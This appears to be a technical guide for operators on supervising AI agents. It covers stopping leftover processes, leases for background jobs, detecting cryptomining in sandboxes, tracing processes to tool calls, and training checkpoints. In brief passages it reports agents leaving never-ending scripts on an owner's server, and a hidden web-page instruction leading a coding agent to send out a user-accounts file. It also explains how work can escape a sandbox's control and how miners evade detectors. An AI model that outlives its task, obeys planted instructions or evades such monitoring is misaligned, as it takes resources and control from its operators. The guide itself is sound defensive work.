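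The final record can help an operator improve the limits. If the same type of server is left running after half of all tasks, the agent's instructions may need a line about stopping it. If a process with an unfamiliar name kept running after the exit request and had used two cores for six hours, someone should investigate. Fedora's developers started with a similar record in July 2016, when they added log messages about leftover processes that systemd had to kill by force, before changing any default.

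If the operator suspects an intruder, the supervisor should freeze the group at once, without a grace period, save what an investigator needs, and then kill it. An exit request would give a malicious program time to delete its files.

### Work outside the process tree

An agent can ask another program to do work, and the resulting process belongs to that program. For example, some coding agents can use Docker on the host. When such an agent starts a container, Docker's service creates the process, so the container isn't in the agent's control group. Deleting the agent's sandbox therefore leaves the container running.

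A schedule on the host has the same effect. If the agent adds an entry to cron, a common Linux scheduler, cron starts the command at the next scheduled time and is its parent process. The simplest protection is to give the sandbox no access to the host's schedulers or to Docker.

Cloud machines and cluster jobs are also outside the sandbox's control groups. The cloud account may show fifty machines and the key that created them, but if ten tasks share that key, nobody can tell which machines belong to the task that just ended. A supervisor that guesses wrong could delete another user's work.

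An ownership tag is a label on a resource that gives the task's ID, the responsible person and an expiry time. Control groups already record ownership inside a sandbox, but someone has to tag resources outside it when they are created.

The supervisor should add the tag to each cloud machine. If an agent asks the supervisor for a machine, the supervisor can create it with the correct tag and save the machine's ID in a list. If the agent holds a cloud key and creates the machine itself, it may forget the tag or copy the wrong one from an example. Some cloud providers let an administrator reject any request without the required tag, which prevents missing tags but not wrong values. Before deleting anything, the supervisor can check that the tag matches its own list.

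The supervisor has to start by stopping whatever creates new work. A cloud service can keep a group of machines at a fixed size, so if the supervisor deletes one of five machines, the service replaces it. The supervisor has to delete the group instead. A cluster job can also submit more jobs, so the operator should block the task's submissions before cancelling its jobs. Searching again a few minutes later can find machines that were still starting during the first search.

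Some cloud resources don't support tags. A separate cloud project for each task is safer, because the supervisor can delete everything in the project without searching for tags. It takes more work to set up, though, and may be too much for a ten-minute bug fix. Revoking the agent's key doesn't replace either method, because machines the agent has already started usually keep running.

Some actions can't be cancelled, such as a payment the agent has already sent or a long calculation it has asked an outside company's service to start. For these cases, Sharma and Shah propose that the system record either an action that would compensate for the effect, such as a refund request, or a limited plan for dealing with it. The supervisor can then close the task and still have a record of its remaining effects.

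### When stopping fails

Even SIGKILL doesn't always work immediately. A process waiting inside the kernel for a disk or a network file server sometimes can't be killed until the wait is over. If the file server never responds, the process may remain until someone restarts the machine. It uses no processor time while it waits, but it can still hold memory, open files and a GPU.

If a process survives a kill signal, sending more doesn't help. The supervisor should stop waiting after a minute or so, report the task as not fully stopped, and send no new work to that machine. Similarly, when Slurm can't kill a job's processes within a time limit, it takes the machine out of service until an administrator has looked at it. If the process is inside a virtual machine, the supervisor can usually delete the virtual machine and leave the rest of the host running.

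The supervisor may also crash, perhaps halfway through the procedure. If it kept its list of tasks only in memory, nothing will stop their processes afterwards. It should save each task's ID, control group and deadline to disk before starting the first process. After a restart, it can compare this list with the existing control groups and stop any whose task is over. Every step should also be safe to repeat, so that cancelling a job twice doesn't halt the rest of the clean-up.

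Alternatively, the operator can make tasks end when the supervisor does. The Windows setting described above has this effect. On Linux, the supervisor can ask the kernel to kill the first process of each PID namespace if the supervisor dies, which also kills the rest of the namespace. This guarantees that no task outlives its supervisor, but it means a brief software fault destroys every agent's unsaved work. This approach is acceptable for ten-minute tasks but a poor choice for a three-day training run.

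An operator can also stop every process by accident. If the supervisor is a systemd service and starts its agents inside its own control group, systemd's default kill mode kills all of them whenever someone restarts the supervisor for an update. Changing the mode to "process" would keep them alive, but the systemd manual advises against that mode. It's better to have systemd manage each task as a separate unit with its own control group.

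A forced kill can also interrupt a program while it is writing a file. The kernel still saves the data it has already received, but the rest is lost, so the file may end in the middle of a line. Programs can avoid this by writing to a temporary file and renaming it when complete. On an ordinary Linux file system, the rename replaces the old file in one step, so other programs find either the old version or the new one. Training jobs should save their checkpoints the same way.

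Coding agents often run into a smaller version of this problem with Git, which creates a lock file while it changes a repository's records. If the supervisor kills Git before it removes the lock, later Git commands that need the lock fail with a message that another Git process seems to be running. This doesn't matter if the supervisor deletes the sandbox. If the next task will use the same folder, the supervisor can remove the lock, but only after confirming that no process from the old task is still running and that nobody else is using the repository.

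## Rules for background processes that should keep running

Some processes should keep running after the task that started them ends, such as a preview server that a developer is still using or a training job that will finish tomorrow. The supervisor, which otherwise kills everything when a task ends, therefore needs a way to make exceptions. Each exception should last only as long as someone still wants the process.

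### What agents leave running on purpose

Some background processes, such as development servers, should keep running. A file watcher, which rebuilds a program whenever its source files change, is useful for as long as someone is editing. Tests may need a database that stays up between runs. An agent may also watch a new release for errors, or launch a training job on Monday and read the results on Tuesday. Anthropic suggests using its cloud scheduler, which runs jobs with no session open, for overnight summaries of failed tests and weekly checks of a project's dependencies.

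A ban on background processes would break all of these. If a user turns off background commands in Claude Code, it stops any command that reaches its timeout. With the default timeout settings, a development server would then run for at most ten minutes.

OpenAI's Codex used to stop background shells whenever someone interrupted the agent. This surprised and annoyed users who were running local servers and file watchers. A change recorded in *Agent IDE*, an adapted copy of the Codex source code, ended this behavior, and stopping background shells now takes a separate command.

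Agents with unrestricted permission to run background processes can leave them running indefinitely. Ash, for example, started two scripts that never end, which Shapira and colleagues describe as a permanent change to the owner's server.

### A register of background processes

One way to avoid both problems is to require registration. An agent may leave a process running only if the supervisor has an entry for it, such as this one for a preview server:

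| Entry | Example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Task 512, started by Maria | Supervisor |
| Purpose | Preview of the new checkout page | Agent |
| Resource cap | One core and 1 GB of memory | Supervisor, after a request from the agent |
| Expiry time | 12:30, renewable until 20:00 | Supervisor |
| Stop command | `npm run stop-preview` | Agent |

The agent knows what the server is for and how to shut it down cleanly. It shouldn't choose the owner or the expiry time, because it could give itself permission to run the server indefinitely. The supervisor can't check whether the stated purpose is true, but a person who finds the server a week later can use that purpose to decide whether anyone still needs the server.

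The stop command is also code that the agent wrote. The supervisor should run it inside the sandbox, with the agent's permissions and a short time limit, and kill the process's control group if the command fails.

To find unregistered processes, the supervisor can put each tool call in its own control group, as Zheng and colleagues' wrapper does, and each registered process in another. When the call returns, any process still in its group is unregistered, and the supervisor kills it, even if it is a server that the agent started with nohup. The supervisor should give the reason in the command's result and explain how to register the server, or the agent may start it again.

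Scheduled jobs need entries too. When the entry expires, the supervisor deletes the job from the schedule.

Existing tools do parts of this. Docker's background-jobs tool gives each job an ID, lists its status and running time, and can stop a job together with its child processes. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, /ps shows each background terminal's command and up to three recent lines of output, and /stop ends all of the session's background terminals. Developers can use these tools to see what is running, but not why it is running or how long it should continue.

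OpenClaw allows up to 16 background services per session and 64 across the gateway, the program that hosts the sessions. At the limit, new services fail to start and existing ones keep running. This protects useful services, but four sessions with 16 forgotten services each would prevent every other session from starting one. OpenClaw also tracks processes that ordinary commands leave behind, but it doesn't count them towards the limit, so an agent can have more than 16 background processes.

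### How a lease works

The expiry time in the register works best as a lease, which is permission to keep running that expires unless someone renews it. The renewal usually comes with a heartbeat, a regular signal that the sender is still there. With a 30-minute lease and a heartbeat every ten minutes, the steps are:

1. The supervisor registers the process, sets the expiry time 30 minutes ahead and saves it to disk.
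2. Every ten minutes, the harness running the task sends a heartbeat. The supervisor checks that the task is still open and moves the expiry time to 30 minutes from now.
3. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive, the supervisor leaves the expiry time where it is.
4. When the lease expires, the supervisor runs the stop command, waits for a grace period and kills whatever remains.

Suppose the lease starts at 12:00 and the harness renews it at 12:10 and 12:20, then crashes a second later. The last renewal set the expiry time to 12:50, so the process runs unattended for at most 30 minutes. If the harness had crashed just before the 12:30 renewal, the process would have run unattended for only 20 minutes.

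With a lease of length *L* renewed every *R* minutes, the unattended time is between *L* − *R* and *L*, plus the grace period and any delay before the supervisor acts. With a cap of two cores, running for 30 minutes uses at most one core-hour.

A shorter lease wastes fewer resources but makes it more likely that a process still in use will be killed. In the example, the process would survive losing the renewals due at 12:30 and 12:40 if one at 12:45 got through. With a five-minute lease and a renewal every four minutes, losing a single renewal would kill a server that someone was using.

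Leases also have to allow for computers that sleep. If the supervisor counts ordinary clock time, a laptop that sleeps overnight will wake with every lease expired, and the supervisor may stop everything before the owners can renew. Anthropic's Claude Code avoids a similar problem: its supervisor reconnects to background sessions after sleep and doesn't count the gap as idle time. A lease could count only the time the machine is awake, since the process doesn't run while the machine sleeps.

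If the supervisor dies, nothing can enforce the leases it granted. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code's background sessions stop unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute. The sessions effectively have a one-minute lease that only a working supervisor can renew.

### Who may renew a lease

If a process can renew its own lease, the lease never expires. A forgotten server usually still works and can send heartbeats for years. The supervisor can use heartbeats to detect a crash or hang, but it needs separate evidence that someone still wants the server.

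The evidence for keeping a background process running should come from a live task or a person. The supervisor should check the task's state in its own records rather than rely on the agent's word. A task that is waiting for a training job is still open even though the agent is idle, so the harness can keep renewing the job's lease.

An agent stuck in a loop also has an open task, so its harness will keep renewing. The register therefore needs a latest end time that renewals can't extend, such as 20:00 for the preview server. After that, a person has to approve more time. People can't approve a server every ten minutes, so their approvals should last longer, perhaps a day for a preview and a few months for a weekly report.

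Claude Code's /loop command, which repeats a prompt at intervals, combines renewal by the model with a fixed limit. If the user doesn't set an interval, the model chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour before the next run. According to Anthropic, if the model neither schedules another run nor stops the loop, Claude Code runs the prompt once more about 20 minutes later. If the model again doesn't schedule a run, the loop ends.

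The model can therefore keep its own loop going, but only for seven days. Anthropic makes all recurring tasks in a session expire after that time to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. A task that runs every ten minutes can still run about 1,000 times before it expires, using model time on each run. Anthropic tells users who need longer to cancel the task and create it again before it expires. The model has tools for both steps, so it could presumably renew its own loop unless a person has to approve the new task.

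OpenClaw uses "heartbeat" differently. By default, its gateway wakes the agent every 30 minutes and prompts it to work through a checklist, which the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could edit. This heartbeat shouldn't renew leases, because it arrives whether or not anyone needs the process.

### Limits in current products

Hosted sandboxes add another time limit. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, lets developers turn off the time limit on a command so that long jobs can finish. The developer then has to make the sandbox's own timeout longer than the job. If a two-hour job hangs in a sandbox with a 12-hour timeout, it may run for ten hours longer than it should.

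The table compares the documented rules, with the date of the documentation where known.

| Product and type of work | Date | Documented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, background command in a local interactive session | November 2026 | No time limit; ends when the session exits or output exceeds 5 GB |
| Claude Code, background command in an unattended run | November 2026 | Ends at a time limit |
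| Claude Code, idle background session | November 2026 | Session process stops after about an hour |
| Claude Code, scheduled tasks in a session | November 2026 | Recurring tasks expire after 7 days; at most 50 tasks per session |
| Claude Code, cloud scheduled tasks | April 2026 | At most one run an hour; no open session needed |
| Codex, background terminals | May 2026 | User can list and stop them; no expiry or idle limit documented with these commands |
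| OpenClaw, background services | Undated | At most 16 per session and 64 per gateway |
| E2B, background command | Undated | Command limit can be off; sandbox timeout still applies |

Claude Code's rules for background processes are strictest when nobody is watching the session. Anthropic sets no time limit on background commands in interactive sessions in a terminal, the desktop app or a code editor, presumably because the user can stop them. But a session still counts as interactive if the user goes home and leaves it open, so a server may run all weekend.

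When the user does exit, Claude Code cleans up thoroughly. On macOS and Linux, it also stops processes that detached with setsid.

None of these rules is a complete registration scheme. The documentation describes what the software should do, but doesn't show how many forgotten processes the rules prevent in practice.

### Why idle timeouts miss some processes and stop others

An idle timeout stops a process after a period without activity. It is easy to set up and needs no owner, but the result depends on what counts as activity. If the supervisor measures processor use, the timeout would leave a cryptocurrency miner running because it is never idle. It could also stop a database waiting for the next test or a server that receives an alert once a day, since both may do almost nothing for hours.

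Claude Code decides whether to keep a background session's process running based on the session's activity. Its supervisor stops the process when the session has finished or is waiting for a message, and nobody has opened it for about an hour. The conversation stays on disk and resumes when the user returns, so stopping too early does little harm. A session with a pending /loop run counts as working, so its process keeps running.

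This timeout doesn't stop servers that the session started. By default, the session's background shell commands carry over to its next process, so a forgotten server can outlast the process that launched it. A user can change a setting to make these commands stop when the process does.

A second rule in Claude Code does stop background commands, but it can stop ones that should keep running. On macOS and Linux, it applies when the operating system reports that memory is critically low, the session has been idle for at least 30 minutes, and no agent in it is working. If memory runs low, a training job that a developer started before lunch could be stopped while computing at full speed, because the developer and the model are both idle.

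An operator can make idle timeouts safer by having the supervisor check with the owner first. If a server has had no visitors for a day, the supervisor can ask the owner whether it is still needed and let the lease expire if nobody answers. Some servers can also restart on demand. On Linux, systemd can listen for connections and start the server when one arrives, so stopping an idle server causes only a short delay. This doesn't work for a program that has to run without waiting for a connection, such as one that looks for errors every hour.

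### Handing a process to a new owner

Suppose Maria's task is finished, but a designer wants to use the preview server until Friday. The designer asks the supervisor for the server and accepts a new expiry time, and the server's resource cap starts counting against the designer's allowance. The supervisor changes the owner in a single step, so the server never has two owners or none. The supervisor doesn't transfer the server just because the agent says the designer wants it. If the designer doesn't accept before the old lease expires, the server stops.

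Before a task ends, the operator has to plan for any process that may outlive it. Such a process needs a control group outside the task's own, or it will be killed with the task's other processes. The supervisor should then subtract the process's cap from the task's allowance, or the agent could get extra resources by registering more processes.

The sandbox is a bigger obstacle, because the supervisor deletes the server's container and a running server can't move out of it first. The supervisor can give the server its own sandbox from the start, or it can start a new copy in the designer's sandbox and stop the old one. A new copy can also use the designer's credentials in place of the old task's keys, which the supervisor revokes. A new copy of a training job can continue from a checkpoint.

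When a user moves a Claude Code session to the background, running background commands and scheduled loops move with it, but monitors (scripts that report events to the model) stop. If the main agent is waiting for a sub-agent, any background command the sub-agent started ends when the sub-agent's run ends. Deleting a session stops everything that moved with it.

The record of a process has to move with the process. If a user moves a Claude Code session to the background without waiting for a foreground command to finish, Claude Code stops the command. The agent then has no record that the command started, so it may run it again. This is harmless for a test suite, but rerunning a command that was halfway through changing a database could damage the data. For commands that a user runs as separate background jobs, Claude Code avoids a second run by not restarting a job if its terminal process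 dies.

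## Mining and other misuse that stays within the limits

A preview server with a registered owner, a one-core cap and a lease until Friday can mine cryptocurrency for the whole lease. The supervisor controls how much the server uses and how long it runs, but has no information about what it computes. The limits still cap the loss, and monitoring can reduce it further by catching the misuse sooner. Researchers have studied mining detection for years, though mostly on servers, campus networks and desktop computers with no agent running on them.

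### The most that misuse can cost

For GPUs, the ceiling is:

*U* ≤ min(*B*, *G* × *T*)

Unauthorised work can use at most *B* or *G* × *T* GPU-hours, whichever is smaller. *B* is the budget, in GPU-hours, that the agent has left when the unauthorised work starts. *G* is the largest number of GPUs the agent can hold at once, and *T* is the number of hours from the start of the unauthorised work until its last process stops.

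*B* has to include the hours the supervisor has reserved for running jobs. If the supervisor has reserved 96 of an agent's 100 GPU-hours, the agent's balance is only 4, but a miner inside the running jobs can use the reserved 96 as well. *T* includes the time people need to notice the misuse, decide what to do and stop the processes. If nobody notices, the lifetime limit determines *T*.

Multiplying the GPU-hours by a price gives the cost. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) reports that the median price of renting an H100, a data-centre GPU, on the marketplace vast.ai was $4.18 an hour on 31 May 2026. There were only ten offers, and the cheapest was $1.47, so some operators would lose much less than the table shows. The table also assumes that the budget is too large to be a constraint.

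| Case | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.18 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for a 60-hour weekend | 480 | $2,006 |
| One GPU for a 4-hour task | 4 | $17 |
| A thousand such tasks at once | 4,000 | $16,720 |

Each of the thousand tasks stays within a cap that looks strict, yet together they cost eight times as much as the weekend. Systems that cap individual tasks therefore also need a total budget. A shared budget of 100 GPU-hours would limit the cost of all thousand tasks to $418.

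The same budget would limit the weekend case, since 8 GPUs use up 100 GPU-hours in 12.5 hours. If the mining starts at 8 p.m. on Friday, the budget runs out at 8:30 a.m. on Saturday, so an alarm at noon comes too late to save any of it. An alarm after one hour would save 92 GPU-hours.

The ceiling covers only GPU time. CPU time, storage and model tokens need their own budgets. The ceiling also leaves out the cost of investigating misuse, and the delay to colleagues waiting for GPUs that a miner is using.

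The resource ceiling also does not cover data theft or attacks on other computers. In measurements from *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a simulated data theft drew less power than an idle GPU.

### Why mining can pass as work

A cluster scheduler records which account submitted a job, how many GPUs it holds and when it will end. A miner and a training run can look identical in this data. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) notes that job logs often include only the program's name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out". It also mentions researchers who mined cryptocurrency in 2014 on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. They were legitimate users, so a check on who submitted the job would have found nothing wrong.

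High use is a poor warning sign on a machine that people rent or share for heavy work. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a scientific computing cluster where miners got in through notebook servers that users had left unsecured. The operators first relied on alerts for overloaded machines, but legitimate work often triggered them. They then adopted Falco, an open-source tool that checks the commands and arguments of running programs against a set of rules.

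A detection rule can match a known mining program or the usual form of its command line. A specific rule raises few false alarms, but it only catches programs and commands that somebody has already described. The opposite approach, flagging every unfamiliar program, is impractical here because agents write new programs all day.

### Network connections

Most miners work through a mining pool, a server that hands out pieces of the calculation and divides the reward. A miner has to stay in contact with its pool, so its network traffic can reveal it even if its processor use looks normal.

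This signal is easiest to use in a sandbox that can reach only an approved list of destinations. The proxy blocks the connection to the mining pool, and the blocked attempt is a warning. The first warning on the ROME servers also came from a firewall.

An agent that does research on the web may need access to thousands of sites. The operator could block known mining pools, but their addresses change. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules and inspecting message contents are too slow to catch new or encrypted mining. Recent detectors instead learn the patterns of mining traffic, such as message size and timing.

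Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, built a detector of this kind and added a second step to verify its alerts. A classifier first flags connections that resemble mining. The system then sends the suspected server the greeting a miner would send, and confirms the alert if the server answers like a mining pool. In a separate test of this second step, 147 of 149 known pool addresses answered.

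The researchers tested the whole system on six hours of encrypted traffic from a campus network. Of 28,074 connections, 150 came from mining they had set up themselves. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150 and wrongly flagged 3.85% of the legitimate connections.

The false-alarm rate of 3.85% amounts to about 1,075 legitimate connections, so only about one alert in nine was real. The greeting removed all the false alarms without losing any of the 132 detections. The classifier's less sensitive setting found 130, only two fewer.

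These results may not carry over to agents. The researchers chose the miners, and the legitimate traffic consisted of web browsing, video and downloads, not package installations or calls to a language model. The greetings cover only the protocols of Bitcoin, Monero and Ethereum-type currencies, so a new currency may need a new greeting. Confirming that a server is a mining pool doesn't establish that the mining is unauthorised. Shi and colleagues note that their system can't distinguish a researcher who studies mining from someone who mines for profit.

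### System calls

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file or start a process. Miners tend to make certain calls unusually often. For example, programs based on XMRig, a common miner, frequently make the call that gives up the processor so that another program can run.

*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used these patterns to find miners on Linux cloud servers. The system first counts calls across a whole machine to check whether it looks suspicious. If it does, a second model examines each process's recent calls to find the miner. The two steps took about 85 seconds in total. A miner on 8 GPUs stopped that quickly would use about 0.2 GPU-hours, worth less than a dollar.

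The team ran 123 samples of real mining malware in virtual machines, alongside ordinary web servers and databases. Averaged over three settings, one of the models for the first step detected 95.2% of the recordings from infected machines and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the clean ones. In the second step, the best model identified 94% of the recordings from one family of miners and 98% from the other, and misclassified 0.6% of the legitimate recordings as mining.

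The detector still worked when the miners used little processor time. At an eighth of full use, it scored 98% on a measure that combines missed miners and false alarms, while a detector based on processor use scored 33%.

The tests were easier than real use in one respect. For the first step, the researchers trained the model on the first 168 seconds of the recordings and tested it on the last 90 seconds, so it only had to recognise later behaviour of miners it had already seen.

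The legitimate programs were also few and predictable, and included none of the compilers, test suites or training jobs that agents run most. Threads in numerical libraries such as OpenBLAS can yield the processor often while they wait for work, so a data-analysis job might look like XMRig. Before relying on the detector, an operator would need to measure its false-alarm rate on recordings of their own agents.

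The monitoring also uses processor time. When the servers were busy, it raised their processor use by 11% on average. Park and colleagues emphasise an increase of only 0.06 percentage points, but they measured this on a nearly idle machine.

System calls may still be better for detection than network traffic alone. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of security tools that run inside the kernel, describes a study of containers in which the detector was 98.4% accurate with system calls and 87.5% accurate with network traffic. These figures don't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

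### GPU activity and power

Operators can also use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to see how busy a GPU is, how much of its memory is in use and how much power it draws. Processors have hardware counters for events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in fast memory.

Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, tested simple rules on a desktop computer with one GPU. The rules flag a program that keeps the GPU steadily busy and fills nearly all of the GPU's memory. They caught 8 of 10 XMRig configurations and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a performance benchmark. Five programs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and none of them trained a model. Tanana was unsure whether the rules could detect a miner running alongside AI training.

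Other researchers have reported better results. According to Tanana, *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* found that processor counters alone weren't enough to detect GPU mining, but adding GPU measurements raised the detection rate to 99.86%. Another team put a magnetic sensor next to the computer and detected more than 98% of mining, with false alarms below 0.7%. Malware can't tamper with the sensor, but each machine needs one, and customers who rent cloud GPUs can't install them.

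Power measurements may help detect mining, but the evidence is limited. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, an L40S GPU drew 349 watts during simulated training and 87 watts while running a stand-in for a miner. During the simulated mining, the GPU's reported utilization was 0%, although it was running at its highest clock speed. That combination would be easy to detect, but the test used only one artificial miner on one GPU, and real miners in other studies kept the GPU more than 90% busy.

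### Pearl, whose mining is matrix multiplication

Traditional mining repeats a calculation that has no other use. Pearl, a cryptocurrency network, uses matrix multiplication, which also makes up most of the computation in training and running neural networks. The design comes from *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025). Pearl's promoters say the same GPU time can do AI work and earn cryptocurrency.

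Basu examined whether miners do useful AI work. Pearl's rules check that a miner multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where the matrices came from, so random ones pass. The most popular mining program appeared to contain no code for running AI models, so Basu concluded that the network produces no useful AI computation. The evidence is incomplete because it comes from a text search of one program and from workers in one pool, which had about a fifth of the network's computing power.

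The measurements of GPU activity matter more for detection. They differ sharply from those in the other two studies:

| Source | What mined | GPU activity during mining |
|---|---|---|
| Tanana | XMRig | About 92% busy; at least 96% of GPU memory in use |
| *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* | Artificial stand-in for a miner | 0% busy, according to the GPU; 87 watts |
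| Basu | Pearl miners | 95–100% busy; 2.7–3.7 GB of GPU memory in use |

A rule based on one of these profiles can miss the others. Tanana's memory rule would miss Pearl, since 3.7 GB is only about 15% of the memory on one of the GPUs that Basu used. The power study has a more basic problem because its simulated training consisted only of continuous matrix multiplication. A detector that learned from it would probably classify Pearl mining as training.

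Pearl mining differed from serving a large language model, which Basu expects to need 16 to 40 GB of GPU memory and much more data traffic between the memory and the processing units. But a small model or a speed test of GPU code may also keep the GPU busy while using little memory. Basu suggests rental companies could recognise mining by its constant high use and low data traffic, but did not test how many research jobs also fit that description.

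The type of arithmetic might help reveal mining. Pearl multiplies small whole numbers, while most training uses fractional numbers. But many companies also run finished models with small whole numbers to save memory, so this signal would work better on a training cluster than on one that serves models.

If a miner used matrices from a real AI job, as Pearl's design allows, the mining and the job would be partly the same calculation. An administrator then couldn't tell from GPU activity whether someone was mining. The mining program would still have to communicate with a pool or the Pearl network, so network monitoring becomes more important as mining looks more like AI work.

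Mining on someone else's GPU can also be profitable when mining on a rented one isn't, because the thief doesn't pay the rent. Based on Basu's estimates, an H100 would earn about $1.63 an hour, much less than its median rental price. Even that figure may be too high. In Basu's own test, several smaller GPUs cost $5.70 to rent and earned cryptocurrency worth about $0.95, although by Basu's estimates that type of GPU should nearly break even.

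### Activity between tool calls

Unlike an ordinary server, an agent's sandbox should usually be idle while the agent waits for its model, so a process that uses a lot of compute between tool calls is worth investigating.

This isn't reliable if the operator measures the whole machine. In the AgentCgroup study, Zheng and colleagues found that only 55% of bursts in processor use happened during tool calls with one model, and 30% with the other. The second model ran on the same machine as the tools, which kept the processor busy between calls. The operator should therefore use control groups to measure the tools separately from the harness and the model.

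The signal is most useful for registered background processes, because the supervisor already stops the others when their call returns. The supervisor can compare a registered process's activity with its stated purpose. A preview server with no visitors should use almost no processor time, so one that keeps a core busy all night needs an explanation. A registered training job is supposed to be busy between calls, so the signal can't distinguish it from a miner.

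The same comparison can reveal misuse other than mining. If someone uses an agent's GPUs to train a model for a private project, the job doesn't contact a mining pool or run a mining program. Its GPU activity is that of real training, so the operator can detect the misuse only by noticing that the work doesn't belong to the task.

### Tracing a process to a tool call

To decide whether a process belongs to a task, the operator needs to know why it started. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records both the agent's exchanges with its model and the resulting activity on the computer. Small programs in the kernel copy the messages before encryption or after decryption, and record events such as new processes, opened files and network connections.

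AgentSight connects the two records in three ways. It traces each process back through its parent processes to the agent. It looks for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. It also searches the details of later system calls for file names, web addresses and commands from the response. A second language model then reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

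Suppose a GPU alert points to a miner. The record might show that a package's installation script started it, and that the agent installed the package in tool call 37. If the model's response contains only an ordinary installation command, the package probably brought the miner with it, and the operator would remove the package. If the response contains the mining command itself, the agent launched the miner directly, and the operator should check what the agent had read beforehand for planted instructions.

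The researchers demonstrated AgentSight in three cases, none of which involved mining. In one, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating a web search with the same mistake. The cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

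AgentSight slowed three ordinary coding tasks, each run three times, by 2.9% on average. That is a small slowdown for a busy team, although the figure may not include all the time and money the second model needs. The record also contains everything the agent sent to its model, including any passwords, so the operator has to protect the record.

The first two methods fail for a job that the agent added to the host's scheduler, because the job starts later and outside the agent's process tree. The text of its command may then be the only link to the agent. For cluster jobs, the operator needs ownership tags. The second model reads the same web pages and files as the agent, so planted text could mislead it too.

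### What an alert should trigger

A supervisor could kill any process that a detector flags. This limits the loss from real miners but destroys work whenever the detector flags a legitimate process, and these mistakes can easily do more harm than the mining.

Suppose agents run 1,000 training jobs a month and one of them is a miner. A detector catches the miner but also flags 1% of the valid jobs, so about ten of its 11 alerts are false. If each valid job has been running on 8 GPUs for 30 hours without saving its progress, killing those ten wastes 2,400 GPU-hours, or about $10,000. The miner would have used 480 GPU-hours if left running all weekend.

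The operator can compare the expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *L* the GPU-hours a miner would use before a person can check, and *K* the GPU-hours lost by killing a valid job. An immediate kill is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

In the example, *p* is 1/11 and *K* is 240. If someone can check within half an hour, *L* is 4. The expected loss is 0.4 GPU-hours from waiting and 218 from killing, so the supervisor should wait.

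On a Friday evening with nobody available until Monday, *L* rises to 480 and the expected loss from waiting is 44 GPU-hours, still less than the 218 expected from killing the job. But if the job saves its progress every hour, a mistaken kill loses at most 8 GPU-hours. The expected loss from killing then falls to about 7, and killing becomes the better choice.

A second source of evidence can greatly increase *p*. Before it kills a process, CryptoGuard checks for other signs of malware, such as an entry in the computer's job scheduler that would start the miner again. Forty of its 123 samples created such entries. This check would be weaker for agents because some have good reasons to schedule jobs.

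CryptoGuard kills every process with the same name as the miner, since some miners keep changing their process IDs. In a sandbox, this could also kill the agent's valid Python jobs if the miner were a Python program that the system lists as "python". Killing the control group that contains the miner would be more precise.

While a person investigates, the supervisor can also take the less drastic step of blocking a suspicious program's network traffic, as CryptoGuard can, which prevents a miner from collecting its reward. A training job on one machine may continue if its data are stored locally, but a job spread over several machines would stall. Freezing the processes instead doesn't free the GPU, so the rental charges continue.

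An immediate stop makes sense when there is strong evidence, such as a confirmed connection to a mining pool from a sandbox meant only for fixing a bug. Even then, the supervisor should first save the process list and the relevant logs.

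## What time limits cost long training runs

A training job killed by mistake loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress. A job that reaches its time limit can lose as much if it hasn't prepared for the limit, but much less if it has. Engineers have measured these losses on large training runs managed by people. A job started by an agent would stop and restart in the same way, as long as the agent's code saves the job's progress properly.

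### Why training takes weeks

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the GPUs process a batch of examples and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each step needs the parameters from the one before, so the steps can't run at the same time. Adding GPUs makes each step faster, but only up to a point.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, estimates that training the largest version takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Small models can take weeks too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 days for a model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for one with 7 billion.

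A checkpoint contains what the job needs to continue. *MoFa* (2025) lists the model's parameters, the random-number seeds and the state of the optimizer, which calculates how much to change each parameter. The job also needs its place in the training data, or it may repeat or skip examples. If a script saves only the parameters, the model is usable but training can't resume exactly where it stopped.

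A storage quota, like a time limit, can end a training run, because checkpoints can be very large. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, where each checkpoint took up about 1.3 TB and storage use grew by about 510 TB in 55 days.

In 23 runs that ended abnormally on that cluster, the job lost 0.98 hours of work on average. With 480 GPUs, that is about 470 GPU-hours each time.

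### How often a job should save

A scheduler's time limit is known from the start, so a job can save a checkpoint just before it runs out. A hardware failure or a forced kill at a memory cap is unexpected, and the job loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

Only regular saving protects a job against unexpected stops. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure, but the job then spends more of its time saving.

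Suppose a save takes *C* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average, and the job saves every *T* minutes. Saving takes up about *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 minutes of work. This happens once every *M* minutes, so the total overhead is about:

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

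−*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *T* = √(2*CM*)

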